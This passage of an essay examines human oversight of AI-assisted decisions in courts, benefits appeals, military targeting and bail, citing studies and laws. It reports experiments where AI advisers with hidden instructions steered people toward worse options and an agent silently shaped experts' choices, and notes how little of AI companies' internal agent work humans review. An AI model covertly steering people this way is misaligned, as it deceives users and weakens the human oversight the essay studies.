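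Huq argues only against a right that individuals could claim, and a legislature can reserve a decision for humans without creating such a right. He accepts that human decisions may sometimes be useful for wider reasons, such as keeping the law open to revision or limiting how far lawmakers can fix its meaning in advance. A legislature could therefore agree with him about individual rights and still reserve sentencing for judges so that they keep testing the law against new cases.

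## The case for machine advice with a human final say

Most institutions that use AI for serious decisions have avoided choosing between Huq and his critics by adopting a final-say rule, under which a person decides with the machine's advice. The best argument for this compromise is that it keeps someone responsible without wasting good advice. A program can read 300 pages in a minute and notice an exception that a tired official would miss. People can still ask the official for her reasons, and her superiors can discipline her if she had none. She can also reject the program's advice in a case its designers didn't foresee. But the arguments for a human decision-maker all depend on her really making the decision, which critics doubt.

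### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what a human overseer must be able to do. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
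- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

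For most other systems, Article 14 regulates what overseers are able to do but sets few rules about whether they do it. A system can have a clear screen, good training materials and an override button that overseers never use. Overseers who know about automation bias may still be prone to it.

The Act also treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It leaves out purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. According to a recital, AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A program could therefore draft a judgment for a judge to approve, unless national law is stricter, as Italy's Article 15 may be. Because the category depends on the maker's intended purpose, the duties for high-risk AI less clearly apply when a judge asks an ordinary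 chatbot for the same help.

Until these postponed duties take effect on December 2, 2027, European judges' use of AI depends mostly on national law and any policies their courts adopt.

### What courts let judges do

New York's courts adopted an interim AI policy in October 2025 that covers every judge and employee. According to the *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) of the courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, judges and employees must treat AI as an aid to human judgment and decision-making, never as a substitute for either. They must take training, thoroughly review whatever the AI produces, and use only approved generative AI programs, which at first included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The policy warns that general-purpose programs are unsuitable for legal research and writing.

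Approval means only that a program is technologically safe, so a judge may still forbid her staff to use it for a particular task. As the committee summarizes it, the policy doesn't explain how to tell assistance from substitution. A judge who asks Copilot which side has the better argument, agrees with the answer and writes her own opinion could plausibly describe Copilot's role as either.

California's rules on judges' use of generative AI are weakest when judges are deciding cases. Rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. Among other things, the policy must keep confidential information out of public chatbots and require users to check the output. But the rule doesn't apply to judges when they are deciding cases. A separate standard recommends similar precautions for that work without requiring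 them, probably out of respect for judicial independence.

The best survey of how many judges use AI is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). It received 112 replies from a random sample of 502 American federal judges contacted in December 2025.

| How often judges used any AI tool in their judicial work | Share of the 112 |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
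| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Judges preferred tools built for lawyers to general chatbots. About one in five formally prohibited AI in their chambers, about one in four had no official policy, and 45.5% said their court administration hadn't offered them any training.

With 112 replies, chance could move the share who had ever used AI by about nine percentage points either way. Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because nearly four-fifths of the sample didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or comfortable admitting they use it. Only six appeals judges replied. The survey suggests that most federal judges who use AI do so only occasionally, but it can't show how much AI's answers influence their rulings.

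Two federal judges had to withdraw rulings in 2025 because of AI errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi said a law clerk had used the chatbot Perplexity. Both drafts went out in the judge's name before the usual review. Critics of the final-say rule can cite that failure, while supporters can point out that each judge had to answer publicly for what his chambers had done.

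### Automation bias and false comfort

Automation bias is easiest to see where people could check the advice but don't. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people online to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better for every investor. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30.

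Participants were just as easily swayed when told that a bank had supplied the chatbot and had an interest in the outcome. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less. The participants were members of the public making one unfamiliar choice, and an official who handles the same kind of case every day might be harder to sway. But the result is discouraging for rules that rely on warning people about a tool's limits.

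People may also not realize afterward that the advice they received was bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. In purchasing decisions, these advisers shifted preferences toward the inferior options by up to 38 points, yet more than three-quarters of the people they misled called them helpful. An agency that judged its software by asking officials whether they found it useful could therefore learn very little about the quality of its advice.

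The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. Governments justify using flawed or controversial algorithms by promising that people will oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.
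3. The promise therefore makes the algorithms look legitimate without making them safe, and lets agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it.

Clyde (2021) makes a related complaint about power in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. A content moderator at a social network sees only the posts software has selected, and judges them by ticking boxes the company designed. She takes on responsibility for the outcome but has very little control over it. Clyde adds that a company with enough staff to review every decision properly wouldn't need the automation.

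That last point goes too far, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding one. An accountant can confirm in a minute that a set of figures adds up, even if a program needed millions of attempts to find them. Green's argument also depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. If a legislature would otherwise have rejected the software, the promise of human oversight caused the damage Green describes. If the agency would have bought it anyway, even a weak reviewer may catch a few bad errors. But Green is right that agencies should have to test their reviewers, since they routinely test their software.

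### Experts who followed a coin flip

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The paper reports a trial that tested whether experts make their own decisions when they work with an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with some independence. The 50 participants were professionals trained in working out cause and effect from data. Working with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which writes and runs the analysis, each had to estimate whether an advisory program for farmers raised productivity at a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the program.

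They faced four choices on which competent analysts could differ. One, Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent was instructed to argue honestly and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

The analysts chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Winning the coin flip therefore raised an option's chance of being chosen from roughly 14% to 86%. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

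The coin flips had less direct effect on the final recommendation. The agent's preference about the recommendation moved it by 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If it holds up, a person can have a genuine final say over a conclusion that the agent's preferences on earlier choices had mostly settled before it reached her.

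KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the trial used one task with artificial data, and that the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The agent was also told to take a side, which ordinary agents aren't. Without that instruction, however, it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so agencies that all used it could mistake the agent's own preferences for independent agreement.

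None of these choices was a mistake. The analyses done with the agent were much sounder in other ways. Only 6% had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. That might please someone who only wants a competent analysis, but the final-say rule is supposed to make a named person responsible for these judgment calls, and a reviewer who looks only for errors won't find them.

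Expertise seems to help more with errors than with judgment calls. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often slowed down to inspect the agent's work. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

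AI companies rely on human approval of work that people mostly haven't seen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. Senior staff still decide whether to release a model, but AI agents increasingly prepare, filter and summarize the tests that inform the decision.

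### Five minutes in Nevada

Nevada has applied the final-say rule to appeals from people denied unemployment benefits. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing by video. Google software then reads the transcript and documents, compares them with the law and earlier cases, and drafts a ruling for a referee to approve. The state employment department's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) calls this "human centered" AI.

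The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported the original estimate that an employee took three hours on average to write a ruling, while the AI could issue one within five minutes. That comparison leaves out the referee's review. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an official said the draft took two minutes and the referee could spend another three to five minutes checking it.

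The rough estimate below of what fits into that time uses illustrative word counts and assumes a referee who reads 240 words a minute.

| What the referee reads | Length | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The draft ruling | 1,000 words | 4 minutes |
| The transcript of a one-hour hearing | 9,000 words | 38 minutes |
| Letters, payslips and other documents | 5,000 words | 21 minutes |

In five minutes the referee can read the draft, see whether its conclusion follows from its reasons, and perhaps look up one section of the law. She can't compare it with the evidence. Suppose a claimant testified that she quit because her employer had halved her hours, and the draft says only that she "resigned for personal reasons". The ruling would be wrong, but nothing in it would look suspicious. Links from each finding to the transcript would help the referee check those findings, but they wouldn't help her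 notice testimony the draft leaves out.

She would have a much better chance of noticing if she had held the hearing herself and still remembered it. Five minutes might then be enough for a simple case, though it would be far too little for someone who had never heard the claimant speak. The referee's findings also matter later, because under Nevada law a court reviewing the case must normally accept the facts found by the state's appeal bodies if some evidence supports them.

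By the time the state released the tool in early 2026, its estimates had changed. Officials told The Nevada Independent, in a story reprinted by Carson Now, that a ruling without AI took from ten minutes to several hours. A spokesperson said the AI took five minutes and human review could add 10 to 30. A three-hour case would then take 35 minutes at most, saving about 80% of the time, but a ten-minute case would take longer with the tool than without it.

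These longer reviews partly answer a critic, quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, who said the promised savings would appear only "if the review is very cursory". But reviews may not stay that long. State Senator Skip Daly worried about what happens after the first few months: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If drafts are usually right, a referee who reads every transcript will find nothing wrong most days, and a backlog gives her a good reason to stop reading them all.

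As precautions, Nevada's contract required a 90% success rate, and the state tested the system on old appeals, which revealed errors that delayed the release, according to Ground News' *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals*, a summary of the Nevada Independent's reporting. Two employees are also supposed to verify each draft before a referee signs it. But at exactly 90%, one draft in ten would still be wrong, and the reviewers would have to find it. Claimants can't do much to help them. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the Nevada Independent, objects that claimants can't opt out and may not even know that the state used AI.

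### A thousand targets in a day

The time available for human approval matters most when the decision is to kill. The software company Palantir supplies the US military with Maven, a system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders select targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

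This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Five teams working around the clock would have had about seven minutes for each one, and fifty teams would have had 72 minutes. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June.

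Amodei's statement about the final decision may well be true, but the public doesn't know whether Maven recommended the school, who approved the strike, or what that person could check. If an old database listed the building as military, even an officer who carefully compared a recommendation with that database would have approved it. A person can catch this kind of error only with a separate source of information, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it.

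### Judging before seeing the advice

Defenders of the final-say rule reply that institutions can design it better. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) suggests asking whether the human has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the machine's output. Incentives are often easy to improve. If an official can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it, the official has an incentive to agree. An agency could require a short explanation either way and stop penalizing reviewers who work slowly.

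The most promising measure is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In 77% of the decisions in Anthropic's trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the expert's view first or make the best case for every option, but the researchers didn't test either idea.

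Several experiments are relevant to the question but don't settle it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asks for their own answer first. With these interfaces, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they were just given an explanation with the suggestion, but they liked the interfaces less. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players in a trading game could draft an offer and then get an AI's comments on it, but the comments had very little effect on what they finally did.

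In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some stated a preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and neither conversation changed how much people gave. Everyone who received advice had stated a preference first, so the experiment can't show that doing so was why the advice had no effect. People may also hold firmer views about their own money than about a statistical method.

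Other results suggest that forming an opinion first gives people limited protection against being swayed by AI. When the agent in Anthropic's trial disagreed with a view that analysts had already expressed, they switched sides 60% of the time. They had only mentioned that view in conversation, though, and might have defended a signed one more firmly. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice tended to move people away from their initial leanings, even though the AI was inclined to flatter them (Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026).

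Reviewers should sometimes change their minds after seeing the machine's advice, because otherwise the advice is useless, but a reviewer who always does so adds nothing to the decision. If the agency records each reviewer's judgment before showing them the advice, it can see how often they change their minds and in which kinds of case.

If Nevada's referees had to reach their own ruling in every case before opening the draft, most of the time savings would disappear. The state could instead choose one appeal in ten at random and have a referee decide it without seeing the draft. If those cases took three hours each and the others 35 minutes, the average would be about 50 minutes.

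The state could then compare the two groups. If referees who hadn't seen the draft reached a different result in 12% of cases, while those who had seen it overruled it in only 2%, the draft would probably be influencing about one ruling in ten. The comparison wouldn't show who was right, since two referees working alone also disagree sometimes. But the state would learn how much its referees' approval depends on having seen the draft, which it can't learn by counting signed rulings.

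## Whether unaided people decide better or worse

Nevada would need a standard of correctness that depends on neither the referee nor the draft to find out whether its referees rule better with the draft or without it. Researchers have used several such standards, including facts that came to light later, the law as the researchers read it, the preferences of experts and the opinions of ordinary people. The same program can do well by one standard and badly by another, so a study's result can depend on which one it used.

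### People, machines and the two together

The broadest comparison, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the software it covers is now old. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did best where people already outperformed the software, and on tasks that involved creating content.

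Two of the experiments show the pattern. In one, people and a program had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the program 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, they had to identify birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time, the program 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the program at identifying birds could apparently tell when to ignore it.

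Some arithmetic explains why advice from a good program can be hard to improve on. Suppose the program is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer repairs a share *r* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Together they are right in this share of cases:

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-s) + (1-a)\,r$$

If the program is right in 73 cases out of 100 and the reviewer corrects a third of its 27 mistakes, she gains nine cases. She improves on the program as long as she overturns fewer than nine of its 73 right answers, or about one in eight. If a newer program is right in 95 cases and she still corrects a third of its mistakes, she improves on it only if she overturns fewer than about one right answer in 57. A reviewer who improved the old program's results could therefore easily make the new program's results worse.

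*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Ethan Goh and colleagues, compared doctors without GPT-4, doctors with it, and GPT-4 alone on difficult written medical cases. Expert graders marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing whose answers they were reading. Doctors with their usual reference works typically scored 74%, and doctors who also had GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of what it could have contributed.

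People and machines seem to work better together when they judge separately and their answers are pooled. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. They made their diagnoses separately before the researchers pooled them, which is much closer to Condorcet's independent voters than to an official reading a recommendation. Unlike real patients, though, the written cases came with an agreed diagnosis.

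### Legal work without an answer key

The largest trial of AI in courts measured speed more convincingly than correctness. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

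Districts with more judges in the fully trained group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Litigants appealed a slightly smaller share of rulings, and the quality of the writing rose slightly.

Neither measure shows whether more of the rulings were correct. People appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, and a well-written wrong judgment could discourage them. The training also steered judges toward polishing and summarizing text and away from open-ended legal questions, so the trial is better evidence about help with drafting than about advice on who should win. Still, litigants who have waited years for a ruling have good reason to care about speed, and Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union.

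In another study, described in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026), sixteen professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then compared anonymous answers from colleagues and AI models. The professors preferred the AI answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Anonymity kept them from favoring their own side, but they may have preferred a fluent, thorough answer to a terse one that was just as correct. Explaining contract law to a student is also easier than deciding a dispute in which both parties have a plausible argument.

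### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The case came from the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whose army had supported forces that attacked civilians. The question was whether someone who helps war criminals is guilty only if he "specifically directed" his help toward their crimes.

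Spamann and Klöhn gave some participants a precedent that supported the conviction and others one that undermined it. They also varied the defendant, who either deeply regretted the violence and had worked for reconciliation or publicly mocked the tribunal. His later attitude had little or no bearing on the legal question.

When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did 91% of the students but only 40% of the judges. With the same precedent and an unrepentant defendant, every judge upheld the conviction. Only 31 judges took part across four versions of the case, so the judges' percentages rest on very few people. Three of the judges also voted to overturn the conviction after writing reasons for upholding it, which GPT-4o never did.

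Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, but it still treated the two defendants alike. They then reran the original experiment with other models and settings, and in 12 of 14 reruns the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

In the experiment, following the precedent counts as following the law, but the precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully reject it. One panel of the tribunal's own appeal judges acquitted Perišić in 2013 because nobody had proved specific direction, but a year later another panel held that the law didn't require it.

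### A crash in Kansas or Nebraska

The models had a bigger lead in a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. Two friends who live in one state crash in another, and the passenger is severely injured. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. One of the states is Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, and the other is Nebraska, which has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

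Which law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. They counted a decision as correct if it matched these readings.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law, so defined |
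|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Similar scores can come from very different behavior. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state every time, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming, while the judges' decisions were much less regular. The judges had only 50 minutes and no law clerks. GPT-5's 200 decisions came from one model answering repeatedly, so they show how consistent that model is rather than how 200 different judges would decide.

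Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer. One judge pointed out that the crash, the rental car and the hospital were all in Kansas, and thought the friends' shared home in Nebraska "trivial" by comparison. The experiment counted that judge's decision as an error, although South Dakota law may well allow it. Wyoming's rule gives one clear answer. If the four Wyoming versions of the case count equally, the judges followed the rule about 77% of the time, compared with about 45% for the South Dakota versions. GPT-5's lead over the judges was therefore about 23 points where the law was clear, roughly half its overall lead.

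### Whether judges should always follow the rule

Legal scholars call strict adherence to legal rules *formalism*. *Legal realists* hold that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own values, and many think judges should sometimes do so. A formalist would conclude from the crash experiment that GPT-5 did the job properly, while a realist may think it did not account for what was at stake.

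When the judges departed from the law, they tended to do so by not applying the cap. They applied it in 31% of decisions, while the law as the experimenters read it required it in 46%. The shortfall was larger under South Dakota's flexible test than under Wyoming's fixed rule. Apparently some of the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages and used whatever discretion the law gave them to avoid doing so. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional.

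That favors the realists, but the Kansas court openly changed the law for everyone and gave its reasons. The judges in the experiment mostly didn't mention what the cap would do to the woman. If judges avoid a cap without saying so, one person can receive $250,000 and another with the same injuries $750,000, depending on who hears the case, without either knowing why.

Posner leans toward the realists. In an April 2026 lecture summarized in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that the models decide like law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but perhaps because students have never run a trial or questioned a lying witness. Students could lack those skills and still be right about when to follow a precedent. It's also hard to see how the judges showed wisdom by treating a remorseful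 man's wartime conduct as less criminal than a rude man's.

Posner's explanation for the models' behavior is more persuasive. The models learn from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as following from the law and leave out any other motives. A model trained on this "official story" may decide cases as if the law were judges' only motive.

How much this matters depends on what the lawmakers wanted. If a statute sets an income limit for a benefit, an official who relaxes it for people she likes is doing her job badly. If the legal test is the "most significant relationship", a program that gives the same answer in 100% of cases may have turned a flexible test into a fixed rule, which comes close to fettering discretion. Neither experiment included a case in which nearly everyone would agree that the rule gives the wrong result, so neither can show whether GPT-5 would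 identify one.

### Bail and the people nobody releases

Bail decisions look easier to score, because a released defendant either comes back to court or doesn't. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand New York City cases. They estimated that it could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 41.9% with no increase in what they called crime, which was mainly missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released then failed to appear.

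New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight, but Posner and Saran note that many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. Part of the program's advantage therefore came from being designed around the statute's one goal, when the judges had several. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this objection by estimating that the program could also reduce other kinds of crime, including violent crime.

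The harder difficulty is that nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. If a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and a program would release a slightly different 60, nobody can see how the defendants released only by the program would have behaved.

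| Defendants | Number | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and program both release | 40 | 4 |
| Judge releases, program would jail | 20 | 8 |
| Judge jails, program would release | 20 | Nobody knows |
| Judge and program both jail | 20 | Nobody knows |

Of the 60 defendants the judge released, 12 missed court. Under the program, the four in the top row would still have missed court, along with an unknown number of the 20 in the third row, whom the judge jailed. If those 20 had behaved like released defendants with similar records, perhaps two would have missed court, giving the program six failures, half as many as the judge. But the judge may have jailed them because of something that wasn't in the file, such as a remark about a cousin abroad with a spare room. If 12 of the 20 would have missed court, the program would have had 16 failures, and the judge was right to go against the file.

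Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 60. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 80, whose outcomes they know, and have the program select 20 of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 60 with the strict judge's 60. If fewer of the program's 60 missed court, the program chose better than the strict judge. This method can't assess defendants whom even lenient judges jail, so the 41.9% estimate still relies on an assumption about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

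### When judges overrule the score

Kleinberg's estimate is for a program whose recommendations take effect, but in practice judges can overrule them. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges released slightly more people at first, then gradually returned toward their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule lenient recommendations for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

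The most direct test of overruling is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. They counted a release as a mistake if it led to misconduct before trial, and used differences between judges to account for not knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they made better use of information it lacked and overreacted less to striking recent events.

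Giving every judge the same power to overrule therefore leads to many bad decisions and a few good ones, but taking the power from everyone would lose what the best judges know. A court could do better by recording each judge's overrides and showing her how they turned out, although a judge who mostly overrules by jailing people would get very little feedback.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. Seeing the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, which is the opposite of what Kleinberg and colleagues found for theirs. The Dane County algorithm adds up points for nine factors such as age and past convictions, whereas Kleinberg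 and colleagues trained a much more flexible program on an enormous set of cases. Neither study can therefore establish whether machines in general are better or worse than judges at setting bail, and a court considering buying a program needs to test it on its own defendants.

### Machines as jurors

The mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025 shows how little anyone can learn from a verdict without knowing the truth. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), law students acted out the case of a Black 17-year-old accused of helping to rob a younger white student. He had stood behind the victim while someone else demanded money. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok received the testimony as text and deliberated.

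The law professor Joseph Kennedy based a simulation on a real case in which he had defended a boy. In the simulation, Claude argued for acquittal from the start, Grok was undecided, and ChatGPT leaned toward conviction. All three eventually decided on not guilty, because the boy's presence and size didn't prove that he meant to help. In the real case, the judge convicted the boy quickly, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

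The trial can't show whether the AI jurors avoided a racist mistake or missed something obvious to anyone who has been cornered in a school hallway. The boy's failed appeal doesn't confirm that he was guilty, because appeal courts generally ask whether the evidence was sufficient to convict. The trial also used students acting from a script of facts instead of the original witnesses.

The deliberations are more informative than the verdict. A student said in a comment published by UNC Law that the models remembered the evidence impressively but kept returning to whether mere presence was enough. The deliberations apparently never covered whether the defendant knew the others involved, which most human jurors would probably want to know.

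Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, compared models with people directly. They asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating each of four pieces of evidence was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Then they asked three models to answer as jurors of the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. (In an earlier attempt, when the models could invent their own jurors, one supplied the manager from the television comedy *The Office*.)

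| Who gave the ratings | Average error, in points | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with their own group's average | 2.03 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | 0.81 too high |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | 2.34 too low |

"Error" here means distance from people's ratings, which may themselves be wrong. The evidence came from cases about confessions, and Saul Kassin and Holly Sukel found in the 1990s that mock jurors gave weight even to confessions they recognized as coerced. Claude's lower ratings could therefore reflect an improvement on human judgment or a tendency to avoid calling anyone guilty, and the study can't distinguish the two. It does show that lawyers who rehearse their arguments on an off-the-shelf model shouldn't expect a real jury to react the same way. Harrington and Stillwell got closer to human ratings by training a model on their own participants'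 answers.

Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, and for that question the answer ordinary people would give comes close to being the correct one. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots matched people's judgments well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others. A court may still find a common practice unreasonable, as when everyone in a trade skips the same safety check.

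### Which decisions anyone can check

The case for letting a machine advise or decide is easiest to test when the correct answer can be established whatever was decided. A later scan can show what a patient had, and an auditor can recalculate a claimant's income. On such decisions, an institution can compare unaided people, people advised by a program, and the program alone. If the program is clearly more accurate, a rule that keeps its advice from people makes their decisions less accurate. The medical studies suggest also testing a fourth arrangement, in which people and programs answer separately before anyone combines their answers.

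In bail, parole, lending and hiring, outcomes are known only for the people who are released, given a loan or hired. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. It could test its cutoff by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants just below it and accepting some losses. Similarly, a court could release a few randomly chosen borderline defendants it would otherwise have jailed, though it could hardly jail people at random.

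Guilt is also a question of fact, but courts seldom re-examine it after a verdict. American courts and governors have cleared more than 3,500 wrongly convicted people since 1989, disproportionately in murder and rape cases, where DNA evidence or a determined lawyer is more likely to be available. Almost nobody reopens an acquittal. Researchers therefore can't say whether a program would be more accurate than a jury.

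Some rulings settle what counts as right. Until a court decides which state has the "most significant relationship" to a car crash, or how many years a particular burglary deserves, there may be no correct answer to compare its ruling with. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the U.S. Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final." Researchers can still measure whether similar cases get similar results and how long people wait, and unaided judges may do badly on both. Such rulings also depend on ordinary facts. The judges' most common factual error in the crash experiment was about which state the injured woman lived in, and a program could catch that error without recommending who should win.

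## Whether a ban on machine advice can be enforced

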